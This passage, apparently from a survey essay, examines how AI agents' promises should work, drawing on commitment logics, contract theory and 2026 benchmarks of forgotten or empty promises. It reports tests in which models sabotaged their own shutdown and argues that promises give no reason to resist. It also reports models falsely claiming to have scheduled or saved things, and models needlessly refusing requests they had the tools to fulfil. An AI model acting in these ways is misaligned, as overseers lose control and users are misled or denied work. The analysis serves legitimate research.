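The promise is still binding even if the assistant has to obey a later order not to email the data. If the operator is the promisor, it can't cancel its obligation by giving an order to its own software, just as a company can't escape a contract by telling its staff not to perform it.

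### Being stopped or corrected

An agent that has made Alice a promise has a respectable-sounding reason to resist being shut down, because shutdown would stop it from doing what she is counting on. This is a practical concern because some models have interfered with their own shutdown. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial experiments. Several models resisted more when their instructions said that they were the only copy and would never run again.

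A promise is a bad reason for an agent to resist being stopped. Alice has a claim to a report, not to the continued running of a particular program. If the operator stops the assistant on Thursday, an employee can send the report, and if nobody does, her complaint is against the operator. The assistant also made its promise with authority that the operator could withdraw, so the promise can't remove that power. And if promises did protect agents from being stopped, an agent could prevent its own shutdown by promising something to enough people, or a stranger could prevent it by asking for promises. The same reasoning applies to correction. An operator that retrains a model because it promises too freely shouldn't have to wait until the model has kept all its promises.

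An operator can break its word by telling the assistant to stop, and this will sometimes wrong people. But the assistant is badly placed to prevent that, since it may not know why the operator wants it to stop. The operator might have found that the figures are false, or that somebody has broken into the system. The assistant can say that Alice is expecting a report on Friday and ask to finish it, but it should stop if the operator says no.

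If the assistant is still allowed to send messages, it should then tell Alice at once that it won't be delivering the report and whom she can ask instead. It should not delay a shutdown to write to her, or send the message after the operator has told it to stop all activity. If the assistant can't write to her, the operator has to, and the operator can do that only if it has a list of the promises its assistant has made.

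## Computer-science models of conditional and revisable commitments

A list of open promises is only useful if something acts on it. Computer scientists began working on both recording promises and acting on them decades before language models, and they used the word "commitment" for both. A program is committed to a plan if it doesn't drop the plan at the first distraction, and it is committed to Alice if it owes her something. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Munindar Singh calls the first kind of commitment psychological and the second social. The assistant needs both, since it could record on Monday that it owes Alice the report and still spend Friday's run on something else.

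### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions play a role that beliefs and desires can't. If the assistant intends to send the report on Friday, it has to work out how to get the figures and check them. The intention also rules out plans that conflict with it, such as letting a colleague take the database offline on Friday afternoon. And it gives the assistant a reason to find out whether its email arrived, and to try again if it bounced.

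Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, expressed these three roles in logic. They defined intention in terms of a persistent goal, which an agent keeps until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. In a looser version, which they call relativised, the agent may also drop the goal when some further condition no longer holds, such as its reason for adopting the goal.

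Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, represented an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI) using branching trees. The agent has one tree for each way the world might be, given what it knows. If the assistant hasn't looked in the shared folder, it considers one tree in which the data have already come and another in which they haven't. The branches within each tree represent what is still open, so the model distinguishes the agent's ignorance from the openness of the future. The agent's goals select some of the branches, and its intentions select fewer still.

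Rao and Georgeff then define three kinds of agent by the rule each follows for giving up an intention. Let φ stand for "Alice has the report":

- A blindly committed agent intends φ until it believes φ.
- A single-minded agent intends φ until it believes φ or stops believing that φ is possible.
- An open-minded agent intends φ until it believes φ or stops having φ as a goal.

If the supplier goes bankrupt on Wednesday, a blindly committed assistant keeps trying to produce the report, while a single-minded one stops. If Alice writes that she no longer needs the report, the single-minded assistant keeps working on it because sending it is still possible. An open-minded assistant can stop in that case, but it can also stop because it would rather do something else.

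None of these rules fits a promise. An assistant that has promised Alice a report should stop trying if she has it, if it has become impossible, or if she releases the assistant, but not because the assistant's own preferences have changed. Cohen and Levesque's relativised goal can express this if the further condition is that Alice has not released the assistant. Rao and Georgeff also mention an agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. A promise requires the reverse, because the assistant owes Alice the report but may change how it produces it.

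Their theorems show how much these rules depend on the agent's beliefs. Rao and Georgeff assume that no agent keeps an intention forever, and prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has achieved what it intended. An assistant would satisfy this theorem if it wrongly concluded on Friday that the email had gone out. To prove that the agent actually succeeds, they also have to assume that its beliefs are true.

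They also prove that a single-minded agent will come to believe it has reached its goal if it does only what it intends and preserves its beliefs from one action to the next. They find it reasonable to expect an agent to remember its beliefs in a world free of surprises, but a language-model agent can fail to do so whenever a session ends. A BDI program keeps an intention in a data structure until a rule removes it, whereas a language-model agent's intention to send Alice her report exists at best as a line of text, which can disappear without the agent deciding to drop the intention.

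### How often to reconsider

An agent also has to decide how often to check whether its plan still makes sense. Checking takes time, and an assistant that went back over Alice's request every minute would get little else done.

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff measured this trade-off in 1991, in a simplified version of a simulated world called Tileworld. Holes appear on a grid, and the agent scores by reaching them before they vanish, moving one square at a time around obstacles. Planning a route takes time that the agent could spend moving. A bold agent followed each route to the end before planning again, while a cautious agent replanned after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and compared each agent's score with the highest score available.

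Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time rethinking plans that were still good. When holes came and went quickly and planning took little time, cautious agents did better, since bold ones often walked to holes that had already gone. Bold agents improved if they also replanned whenever the hole they were heading for vanished. It seems better to reconsider a plan in response to the few events that matter than to reconsider it constantly or not at all.

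For Alice's report, those events are the arrival of the data, a message from Alice, and a change in the operator's instructions. A Tileworld agent is always running and can see when a hole vanishes, but a language-model agent can't react to the arrival of the data unless another program starts it. Its designers therefore decide much of its reconsideration policy when they choose which events will start it.

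The experiment is less useful for deciding how easily an assistant should give up a promise. A Tileworld agent can turn to a nearer hole without wronging anybody, because nobody is relying on it to reach a particular one. But Alice is relying on the assistant's promise, since she has planned her week around the report.

### A promise as a record with a life cycle

Munindar Singh and his colleagues represent a social commitment as a record with four parts: the promisor, the promisee, the condition and the promised act. If the operator is the promisor, as the previous section argued, the Monday promise becomes:

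C(operator, Alice, *the data arrive by noon on Friday*, *Alice has the report by 6 p.m. on Friday*)

Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019), in *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments*, give the full life cycle of such a record. It starts as "conditional" and becomes "detached" when the condition holds, which means that the act is now due. Applied to Alice's week, the model gives these results:

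| What happens | Status of the commitment |
|---|---|
| On Monday the assistant tells Alice about the report | Created, conditional |
| The data arrive on Wednesday | Detached |
| Alice has the report by 6 p.m. on Friday | Satisfied, or "discharged" |
| The data arrived, but 6 p.m. passes without a report | Violated |
| Noon on Friday passes without data | Expired |
| Alice says she no longer needs the report | Terminated, because she released the promisor |
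| The assistant withdraws on Tuesday, before the data arrive | Terminated, because the promisor cancelled |
| The assistant withdraws on Thursday, after the data have arrived | Violated, because the promisor cancelled too late |
| The assistant puts the promise on hold | Pending, until somebody reactivates it |

The parties to a commitment can also change. Mallya and Huhns (2003), in *Commitments Among Agents*, let the promisee assign a commitment, so that Ben could take over Alice's claim to the report, and let the promisor delegate it, so that a new promisor replaces the old one.

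Without a deadline, nobody could ever say that the assistant had broken its promise, because the report might still come. Telang and colleagues use the example of a package due by 11 a.m. Until then, the statement "the package has arrived by 11 a.m." may be false but can still become true. If 11 a.m. passes without a package, the statement can no longer become true.

The exact wording of the act matters too, because the model ignores who brings it about. If Alice's colleague sends her the report first, the operator's commitment counts as satisfied, whereas in stit logic the assistant did not see to it that she had the report. The commitment also counts as satisfied if the act comes about without the condition. If the data never arrive and the assistant sends a report with invented figures, a carelessly worded commitment would still count as satisfied. To prevent this, the act should read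 "Alice has a report based on this week's data".

Some of the rules are too lenient on the promisor. Under the life cycle, the assistant can cancel without violation until the data arrive, so it could withdraw on Wednesday morning because it expects them that afternoon. The moral theories discussed earlier leave that decision to Alice. Mallya and Huhns add that a promisor who cancels generally makes another commitment to compensate. Unlike contract law, they also let the promisor transfer its liability to someone else without the promisee's agreement. Someone building a record for real assistants could fix both problems by requiring the promisee's consent.

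The life cycle counts a commitment as violated regardless of fault. If the assistant deletes the only copy of the data on Wednesday, the commitment is violated that day, because the report can no longer be produced. The same is true if a fire destroys the data. "Violated" therefore means that Alice did not get what she was owed, and somebody still has to decide whether anyone was at fault.

Social commitments suit language models in one way, because they don't depend on what the promisor intends or believes. Singh's example is an airline that books 120 passengers on a plane with 100 seats. The airline can't have the goal of seating them all, but it is still committed to seating each of them.

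Whether a message creates a commitment depends on a shared convention about what the message means. Singh points out that a stockbroker's price quote reports the last known price, while a merchant's quote is usually an offer to sell. In the systems he describes, designers define which messages create a commitment. A language-model assistant writes ordinary sentences, and there is no settled convention for whether "I'll get that to you Friday" is a promise or a forecast. Nothing records the promise by default either, so the model or another program has to recognise it and store it.

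Recording a commitment doesn't make an agent act on it either. Telang and colleagues add rules that connect an agent's commitments to its goals, so that owing something can lead the agent to adopt the goal of providing it. Their proof that the agent's commitments and goals end up in agreement relies on assumptions that limit its freedom to drop them. In a BDI program, these rules are code. A developer can give a language model the same rules as instructions, but the proof no longer applies because the model may not follow them.

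### Checking dates and keeping records in step

A precise record lets software catch some bad promises before anybody relies on them. Mallya and Huhns describe a car rental company that guarantees its cars for two days and promises an immediate replacement if one breaks down. The company closes at weekends, so a customer who rents a car on Friday and breaks down on Saturday gets no replacement. A program that compares the time intervals can detect this problem when the company makes the offer. Suppose the assistant sends Alice the report on Friday evening and promises to correct any error within a day, but its operator runs it only on weekdays. The same kind of check would show that it can't correct an error she finds that night in time.

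The promisor and promisee may also hold different records of the same promise. Telang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that messages are synchronous, so no two can cross. Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, deal with parties who observe events at different times. Suppose the supplier tells Alice at 9.55 on Wednesday that the data are in the folder, and the assistant cancels its promise at 10.00 without checking the folder. The assistant's record shows a permitted cancellation, but Alice's shows a broken promise. Chopra and Singh propose patterns of messages that keep the two records aligned. The assistant could do something similar by checking the folder and asking Alice what she has heard before it changes the status of anything it owes her.

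### Promising a probability

All these records treat a promise as kept or broken according to what happens. But tools fail, and an agent that can't control the result can't honestly guarantee it. Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh argue in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty* (2015) that such an agent should promise a probability, and that others should judge it by its choices. On their definition, an agent keeps its commitment if it follows a policy that, when it made the commitment, had at least the promised probability of producing the result. Logicians of agency call such a policy a strategy.

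Suppose the assistant builds the report with a program that it can run once a day and that succeeds 80% of the time. The assistant promises Alice that if the data arrive by Wednesday, she will have the report on Friday with a probability of at least 95%. The probability is 80% if it runs the program only on Friday, but 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% if it runs the program on Thursday and again on Friday if the first run fails.

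An assistant that follows the two-day strategy keeps its commitment even if both attempts fail, while one that waits until Friday breaks it even if its only attempt succeeds. Thomas Müller's measure of trustworthiness also avoids rewarding luck, but the promise here gives Alice a number to plan with as well.

If Thursday's attempt fails, the chance of success falls to 80%, and nothing the assistant can do will bring it back to 95%. Durfee and Singh don't count this as a breach, because they judge a strategy by its chance of success at the start, and the assistant is still following one that offered 96%. It may change its plans during the week only if its whole course of action, including what it has already done, would have met the promise from the beginning. It therefore can't skip Friday's attempt on the grounds that the promised 95% is already out of reach.

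A promisee can use the probability stated in a promise to decide how to prepare. Durfee and Singh compare a promise with a 95% chance of delivering an analysis within two minutes to one with a 50% chance of delivering it within a minute. With the first, the promisee can prepare to use the result, but with the second she should start doing the analysis herself as a backup.

An agent may choose to promise less than it could deliver. Durfee and Singh simulated a robot that opens a gate for a person, using switches that work 70% of the time. When the robot had time for two tries, one of their planning methods got its best combined result for robot and human by promising about a 75% chance of opening the gate, while two other methods did best by promising about 90%. The weaker promise left the robot more freedom to go to a different switch if a crowd made the first one hard to reach.

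In a variant of the problem, the switch always works, but there is a 50% chance that reaching it will be costly. The robot can promise to open the gate with a probability of 50%, and then open it only if the cost is low. The other 50% is the chance that the robot will decide that opening the gate isn't worth the cost. Alice might accept a 20% risk that a tool will fail but object to a 20% risk that the assistant will prefer another task. A single percentage doesn't distinguish between these risks, so an honest assistant should say which one it means.

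Durfee and Singh leave open what an agent should do when it discovers that its model of the world was wrong. Suppose the assistant learns on Wednesday that its program works only half the time. Two attempts then give a 75% chance of success, and perhaps no available plan gives 95%. If the assistant only has to follow its original strategy, it may ignore a better plan it can now see, but the commitment means very little if the assistant may rewrite it whenever its beliefs change. In *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Singh and Durfee consider an agent that has a set of possible environments and guarantees a probability of success in each. An assistant that couldn't rule out the 50% success rate would then promise Alice 75% from the start.

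These methods assume that the agent has an explicit model of how its actions lead to results and can calculate what each policy achieves. A language model has no written policy that it or Alice could inspect. When it outputs "95%", it has usually generated a plausible number without adding up the probabilities of the histories in which the report goes out. A tester could estimate the real probability by running the assistant many times from the same starting point.

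### Paying to withdraw

Another way to deal with an uncertain future is to let either party withdraw from a contract by paying the other a fee set in advance. Sandholm and Lesser (2001) proposed this in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* as an alternative to contracts that list every event that would change what the parties owe. Nobody can foresee all such events, their combinations soon become unmanageable, and a party that alone observes an event may lie about it. The fee applies whatever the reason for withdrawing, so neither party has to prove what happened.

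Such a contract can allow deals that a fully binding contract can't. In Sandholm and Lesser's example, a contractor wants a task done and a contractee could do it. The contractor may later find someone else to do it, at a price equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, so it expects to pay 50 if it waits. The contractee may later get other work worth anything between 0 and 110, so it expects 55 if it waits. They can't agree on a binding price, because the contractor will pay at most 50 and the contractee wants at least 55.

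Now suppose they agree on a price of 52.5, with a withdrawal fee of 30 for the contractor and 20 for the contractee. Sandholm and Lesser's figures imply that the contractor can expect to pay about 46 overall and the contractee to earn about 62. Both do better than they would by waiting, because each can still withdraw to take an unusually good offer.

The contractor's fee also gives the contractee a reason to wait. The contractee would gain from withdrawing for any offer above 72.5, the price plus its own fee, but if the contractor withdraws first, the contractee is free and collects 30. In the version where the contractee has to decide first, it therefore withdraws only for an offer above 87. Some contracts survive even though one side has found a better offer, but Sandholm and Lesser prove that the option to withdraw can still benefit both sides.

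It can also be wasteful. Suppose the operator may withdraw from Alice's report for a fee of 20, and going without it would cost her 35. On Thursday another customer offers the operator a job that it can do only if it drops the report. It will withdraw for any gain above 20:

| Operator's gain from the other job | What the operator does | Operator's result | Alice's result | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
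| 15 | Keeps the promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | Pays 20 and withdraws | +10 | −15 | −5 |
| 50 | Pays 20 and withdraws | +30 | −15 | +15 |

When the gain is between 20 and 35, the operator withdraws even though Alice loses more than the operator gains. A fee of 35 would prevent this and fully compensate her. A fee of 60 would make the operator refuse a job worth 50, unless Alice accepted a smaller fee. The right fee therefore depends on Alice's loss, which she may not know on Monday and has a reason to exaggerate.

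Her loss also grows during the week, since she can still ask another analyst on Tuesday but not on Friday morning. Sandholm and Lesser suggest fees that rise with time, partly to stop agents from endlessly withdrawing and signing up again. For Alice, a fee of 5 on Tuesday and 35 on Friday would also encourage the operator to warn her early.

Durfee and Singh object that the promisee can't tell from a fee how likely the promisor is to perform. Alice knows that withdrawal costs the operator 20, but not what other jobs it may get. She could ask for a probability of performance as well as a fee.

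A fee influences an agent that cares about its own payoff. A language-model assistant normally has no money, so the operator pays the fee, and the assistant will consider it only if its instructions or training lead it to. The fee must also be part of the original agreement, since compensation alone doesn't cancel a promise.

### Removing the option to defect

A promisor can still break a promise, even one backed by a large fee. A commitment device removes that option or makes it much harder to use. On Monday the assistant could write a small program that checks for the data at noon on Friday, builds the report and emails it. If nothing breaks and nobody cancels the job, there is no longer a possible history in which the data arrive and the assistant forgets to send the report.

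Escrow does something similar for payments. Suppose Alice is buying the report for 100. She gives the money to a third party, which pays the operator when the report arrives and returns the money to her if it doesn't. Alice can no longer take the report and refuse to pay. The operator can still send nothing, but then it doesn't get paid. Both of them now depend on the third party, which has to decide whether an email with a blank attachment counts as a report.

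In Sandholm and Lesser's contracts, each side would like to be the last to say whether it is withdrawing, because if the other withdraws, it can stay in and collect the fee. Sandholm and Lesser therefore have each side send its decision encrypted, and send the key only after receiving the other's encrypted decision. This prevents either side from reading the other's decision early or changing its own afterwards.

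Some multi-agent platforms go further and place a controller program between each agent and the rest of the system to block forbidden actions. Singh calls this regimentation and says that it generally removes the need to model commitments. He thinks it may suit a system that one engineer builds and controls, but not parties who design and run their own software. Alice's operator can't regiment the supplier, but it can regiment its own assistant, for instance by blocking it from deleting data that an open promise depends on.

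A device carries out its instructions even when a sensible promisor would stop. If the data arrive with the secret prices in them, the scheduled program emails the prices to Alice. It also sends the report after she has said she no longer wants it, unless somebody cancels the job. A promise leaves the decision open until Friday, so the promisor can still stop in either case. A device also needs a more exact condition than most promises contain. "If the data have arrived" has to become something like "if a file with this name and this week's date is in the folder", and a file with one region missing would pass that test.

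An assistant needs a scheduler to set up such a device, and it should let the operator switch the scheduled job off. For a report like Alice's, it could schedule itself to run at noon on Friday, rather than scheduling the email. It would then read the promise, look for messages from Alice and the operator, inspect the data and decide whether to send the report. A separate job could alert an employee at four o'clock if nothing had gone out.

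## Experiments on promises that cannot be kept or are forgotten

The assistant can keep its Friday promise to Alice only if it schedules Friday's run on Monday and that run acts on the record of the promise. In 2026 several groups of researchers measured how often language models take these steps.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

Tang and colleagues studied how often assistants make empty commitments, counting only promises to act after the current turn. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a user's message and handing back control, including any tool calls. Unlike a broken promise, an empty commitment is impossible to keep from the start, so a tester who knows the agent's tools can spot one in a single reply, without waiting to see whether the agent follows through.

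Such a promise can fail in three ways:

- In a capability failure, the agent has no tool for the act. It says "I'll email you the report" but can't send email, or "I'll remember that next time" but has no memory between sessions.
- In a temporal failure, the act falls due when the agent won't be running, and it has no way to schedule a run.
- In an agentive failure, somebody else has to act, and the agent can't pass the task on. "A colleague will call you back" fails in this way if no colleague will ever hear about it.

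An agent with the right tool still has to use it. Suppose the assistant has a scheduler and tells Alice that it will send the report on Friday. The promise is anchored if the assistant schedules the job in the same turn, and unanchored if it schedules nothing. It could also tell her "Done, I've scheduled it" when it hasn't. Tang and colleagues count this separately as a false action claim, because it misreports a past action instead of promising a future one, but Alice ends up with the same false belief about Friday. They leave out promises that wait for the user's next message, such as "Once you send the file, I'll review it", because the agent will run again when the user writes.

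### How often models make them

The benchmark consists of 293 requests that invite a promise, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning" or "Have someone contact me about this charge." Four open-weight models (which anyone can download) with 8 to 14 billion parameters answered every request in five setups. One setup had no tools, and another had basic ones such as a clock and a calculator. The other three each added one more tool to the basic ones, either a scheduler, a memory or a ticketing system for human staff. The models played either a general assistant or a support agent for a utility company, and gave 23,440 responses in all.

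A response failed if it contained an empty commitment, an unanchored promise or a false action claim. The four models, acting as general assistants with no tools and no information about their runtime, failed in 45.9% of responses. They made an empty commitment in 37.2% of responses and claimed to have done something they hadn't in 8.7%. Failure rates ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 to 59.7% for Ministral 3. In another 41.2% of responses, the models declined honestly or told users how to get the result themselves, so they can recognise the problem, but not reliably. They did worst when users asked them to remember something for next time, failing in 82% of responses across both roles.

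The failure rate fell to 14.8% with a scheduler, 23.7% with a ticketing system and 28.8% with a memory tool. With the memory tool, though, 10.4% of responses contained a false action claim, typically that the model had saved a preference. With a scheduler, models made 7.6% of the promises that needed a tool call without making the call, even after Tang and colleagues excluded replies that mainly asked for a missing detail, such as the time of the reminder. A model that promises too freely without tools may be the most useful once it has them. Llama 3.1 failed in half its responses without tools, but with a scheduler it made a call for 77% of requests, far more than the other models.

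Failure rates also depended on the model's role. Without tools, support agents failed in 30.6% of responses, less often than general assistants. But 27.3% of the promises they made were agentive failures, compared with 1.3% for general assistants. A model that speaks for an organisation seems more likely to promise work by colleagues it can't reach.

GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, failed in only 4.4% of responses when it had no tools. It mostly declined, and it made no false action claims in its 5,860 responses across all setups. When it had a scheduler, it often asked a question before acting, and it left 1.2% of its promises unanchored. Tang and colleagues conclude that every model still makes some promises without the enabling call, but the evidence for GPT-6.1 Sol is weak because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 4%.

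GPT-6.1 Sol also labelled every response, including its own. It ran with different sampling and reasoning settings from the small models. Bias towards its own responses seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference alone, but another judge needs to confirm the 4.4% figure.

Tang and colleagues measured how often the checker that produced all these labels makes mistakes. Two people labelled 300 responses and agreed almost perfectly on the 100 that both of them read. The checker found 92% of the failures they found, but only 69% of the responses it flagged were failures by their labels. It tended to report an empty commitment where people saw an honest refusal or a question. If every such disagreement counts as a false alarm, and the failures the checker missed are not added, the 45.9% drops to 31.5%.

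The researchers built just over half of the requests from templates, mainly for remembering things and delivering work later, and models failed on these more often. On real voice-assistant commands alone, the guaranteed rate is 18%. The researchers also searched two large public chat logs for suitable requests, but no candidate passed their review because people seldom asked those chatbots to do anything later. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of what small models do when asked to act later than of how often users receive empty promises.

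### Three fixes and their cost

Tang and colleagues tried three ways of preventing these failures. The simplest is to add a few factual sentences to the model's instructions, such as "You run only when the user sends a message." A stricter version, the capability card, tells the model to call the right tool at once and never to promise a later action it hasn't set up. The third runs the checker on each finished reply and has the same model rewrite any reply the checker flags.

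A model can avoid every empty promise by refusing everything, so Tang and colleagues also counted needless refusals, in which a model declines a request it has the tools to fulfill. The table gives the change in percentage points for the four small models as general assistants.

| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
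| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

With no tools, every request is impossible and the model should always decline, so a true description of its runtime gives it a reason to do so. With a scheduler, about two thirds of the requests become possible, but the model has to call the tool to fulfill them, and a description of when the model runs doesn't include that instruction. Stating the facts did help somewhat in the setups with memory or ticketing, where most requests remain impossible.

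The card tells the model to call the tool, but the share of unanchored promises hardly changed, and the models began to decline reminders they could have set. Rewriting replies did less harm with a scheduler, though it raised needless refusals by 5 points in the memory setup. Rewriting also doesn't change the tool calls. If the assistant promised Alice her report but scheduled nothing, the rewritten reply would tell her so, and she could make other plans, but she still wouldn't get the report. To deliver it, the operator would need a check that also prompts the missing call, which Tang and colleagues didn't test.

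A test of single replies can't show whether the assistant later keeps its promise. The checker looks only for a call to a suitable tool and ignores the details, so a reminder set for the wrong Friday passes. Even if the reminder is set correctly, the assistant must still do the right thing when it goes off.

### A simulated week

Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to carry out an intention when the right time or event comes. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts one of their tests, a board game called Virtual Week, for language models. The model goes through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene and picks one of three everyday activities to advance the day. It can also choose actions from a menu that mixes tasks due now with tasks due later and distractors.

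In one step, the scene is breakfast, and the options include taking an antibiotic at breakfast and finishing an intake form. Only the antibiotic is due, because the form has to wait until a portal posts it. Some triggers don't appear in the scene, so the model has to check the clock, its email or another of 11 sources of information. It receives some tasks a day or more in advance, and later messages cancel or change others.

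The score has to penalise both forgetting and acting at the wrong time. Over the whole week, let TP be the number of due actions the model chose, FP the number it chose that were not due, and FN the number of due actions it failed to choose. Then:

Set-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose three actions are due at one step and the model chooses two of them. At another step three more are due, and it chooses one of them and an irrelevant action. Then TP = 3, FP = 1 and FN = 3, so the score is 6 / (6 + 1 + 3) = 60%. A model that never acts scores zero, and one that chooses every action is penalized for false positives. The formula treats a missed action and a mistaken one as equally bad, but with real promises one is often worse than the other. Alice might forgive a late report more easily than a payment the assistant made before she approved it.

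Liu and Gabriel ran eight models in eight setups, and the main pattern appears in five of them. The "prompt" here is a periodic reminder to check the hidden sources, without any information about what they contain.

| Setup | Average Set-F1 | False positives, all models | Hit rate, tasks from an earlier day | Hit rate, changed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60.0% | 199 | 44.6% | 37.5% |
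| To-do list kept by the model | 62.8% | 134 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Prompt the model can switch on | 65.1% | 178 | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| Prompt every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 35.7% | 47.2% |
| Three helper agents and a coordinator | 45.2% | 273 | 10.7% | 20.8% |

GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% with the optional prompt, the highest score of any run. The paper's abstract gives 65.1% as the score of its best agent, which ran on GPT-5.4, but the tables show that 65.1% is the average of all eight models with that prompt.

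Checking more often didn't solve the problem. With a prompt every 30 minutes, the models carried out more of the tasks that depended on hidden sources other than the clock (15.8%, against 10.0% with the optional prompt), but they also took far more actions that weren't due. The helper agents made 1,661 checks, about thirteen times as many as the models with the optional prompt, and did worse on almost everything. Models with the to-do list took the fewest actions that weren't due. The list may also have crowded out distant tasks, since the model could list only its five most urgent. Completion of tasks carried over from an earlier day fell from 44.6% to 37.5%, but the released week has only seven such tasks, so the drop amounts to four fewer completions in 56 attempts.

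### Why acting is harder than recalling

A model that misses a task may have lost the information or failed to use it. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities by testing recall and action on the same conversations. In one scenario a user mentions a cello in the trunk of a car, talks about other things, and later says "I've arrived." The model passes the action test if it reminds the user about the cello. In the recall test, it only has to answer a question about where the cello is.

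The researchers then lengthened the conversations with unrelated material. GPT-4o still answered at least 98% of the recall questions, even at 100,000 tokens, but its rate of unprompted reminders fell from over 90% in the shortest conversations to under 40% in the longest.

A question about the cello contains the word "cello", which leads the model back to the right part of the conversation, but "I've arrived" contains no such clue, so the model has to make the connection without being asked. In three of the benchmark's five categories, more than 94% of the triggers shared no content words with the fact the model should have recalled. In another category, the user states a rule and later proposes something that might break it, usually repeating words from the rule. Accuracy there stayed near 90% at 100,000 tokens, which is good evidence for this explanation.

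Searchable memory can miss a promise because many systems look for stored text that resembles the current message. If an agent promised Alice something on Monday and Friday's session opens with a question about travel expenses, a search based on that question probably won't find the promise. With GPT-4.1, one such system scored 51.6% on TriggerBench. The same model scored 60.0% when it read the whole conversation, and 62.3% with a system that kept important facts permanently in view.

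Most of TriggerBench tests whether a model gives warnings that nobody asked for, which is harder than keeping a promise. When Zhang and colleagues had the user explicitly ask for a warning, GPT-4.1's accuracy on scenarios like the cello rose from 57.4% to 100%. In conversations of 40,000 tokens, it rose from 31.5% to 80.6%. But even with the explicit instruction, accuracy fell to 60.2% in the shorter conversations and 40.7% in the longer ones if the user's final message also contained another request. An assistant could easily forget Alice's report if the message announcing the data also contains a request to fix an invoice.

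Models that give more of the necessary warnings also tend to give more needless ones. GPT-5.2, with reasoning set to high, gave 95% of the necessary warnings but stayed silent in only 44% of the cases where the user had already dealt with the problem. GPT-4o gave only 43% of the necessary warnings but stayed silent in 83% of those cases. We can therefore learn little from a high score for remembering to warn unless the same test also measures needless interruptions.

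### Reminders, lists and stored intentions

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested whether reminders prevent forgetting within a single reply, where a model had to follow a formatting instruction while also answering questions or solving problems. Models were most likely to forget instructions that applied at the end of the reply, such as finishing with a particular phrase. When a prompt repeated the instruction prominently and closed with a reminder, compliance rose to between 90% and 100%. But those prompts also left out a writing task that the others included, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the reminder.

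A list of what remains to be done can help a model, but the model may not act on it. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, had models carry out projects such as a purchase while the user asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and mentioned others that were already finished. Qwen3-235B, without step-by-step reasoning, completed 38% of the projects without error when it had only the conversation, and 55% when it also had an accurate checklist. The rate rose to 84% when software also gave the model a statement at each turn of what the record implied, and to 98% when the software blocked actions that contradicted the record. In one project, the model wrote that the checklist showed a step as done, then repeated the step.

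On PM-Bench, stronger control no longer had an advantage, and showing the model an accurate record worked at least as well as instructing or blocking it. A smaller agent did worse with software that enforced a model's judgement about which task was due than it did with no help. The results probably differ because of what the software has to decide. A record can settle whether the assistant has already sent Alice's report, so software can safely block a second copy. Deciding whether a file with one region missing counts as "the data" takes judgement, and enforcing a wrong judgement makes the error harder to correct.

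Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, similarly divided the work between ordinary code and a language model. Their system stores each intention as a trigger, an action and a status (pending, done or cancelled), which is a simpler version of the commitment records that Singh and his colleagues designed. The code tracks status and compares clock times, while the model identifies new intentions, detects changes and determines whether an event has happened.

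With this store, DeepSeek-Chat's score on PM-Bench rose from 67.7% to 82.9%, the highest in any of these studies. Gemma-E2B, a model small enough to run on a personal device, went from 4.2% to 66.2%. DeepSeek-Chat scored lower with six memory systems that retrieve notes about the past than with no memory, which fits the TriggerBench results. Zhao and Wu say that their small models surpass the best earlier score, which they give as 65.1%. But GPT-5.4 had already reached 79.1%, about four points below DeepSeek-Chat and well above Gemma-E2B.

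*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Pro-Memory, a system that keeps a goal separate from the decision to act on it. Suppose a user asks an agent to share some slides once they have been approved. A later discussion of revisions is relevant to the slides, but it isn't a reason to send them. Pro-Memory reads each new event alongside the original request, then acts, looks for a missing fact or waits. After the agent completes a one-time action, the system removes that intention from its list.

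On PM-Bench, five models scored between 70% and 76% with Pro-Memory, compared with 42% to 52% without memory. In one case, the user cancelled a planned call to an insurance desk. Pro-Memory dropped the plan, but another memory system later proposed the call again. When Bei and colleagues stopped Pro-Memory from removing completed intentions, false alarms increased in both models they tested.

Pro-Memory's advantage over other memory systems is smaller than the comparison with no memory suggests. For some models, it also learned from the scorer's feedback after each simulated day, which the other systems didn't receive. In repeated runs with three models, Pro-Memory beat the best of them by an average of 3.9 points with this feedback and 1.9 without it. Bei and colleagues didn't run Zhao and Wu's store on the same models, so we can't tell from the scores which design is better. They also point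 out that taking an action doesn't prove that the user's goal has been met. Pro-Memory could remove the intention to email Alice even if the email bounced.

*ProMemAgent* (2026) found a similar benefit, in a different test, from storing information with its future use in mind. An agent built on an 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.5%, while GPT-5.4, given the full history, scored 55.2%. The small agent caught slightly fewer of the occasions that called for help, but far more of its interventions were correct.

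### From one week to sixty days

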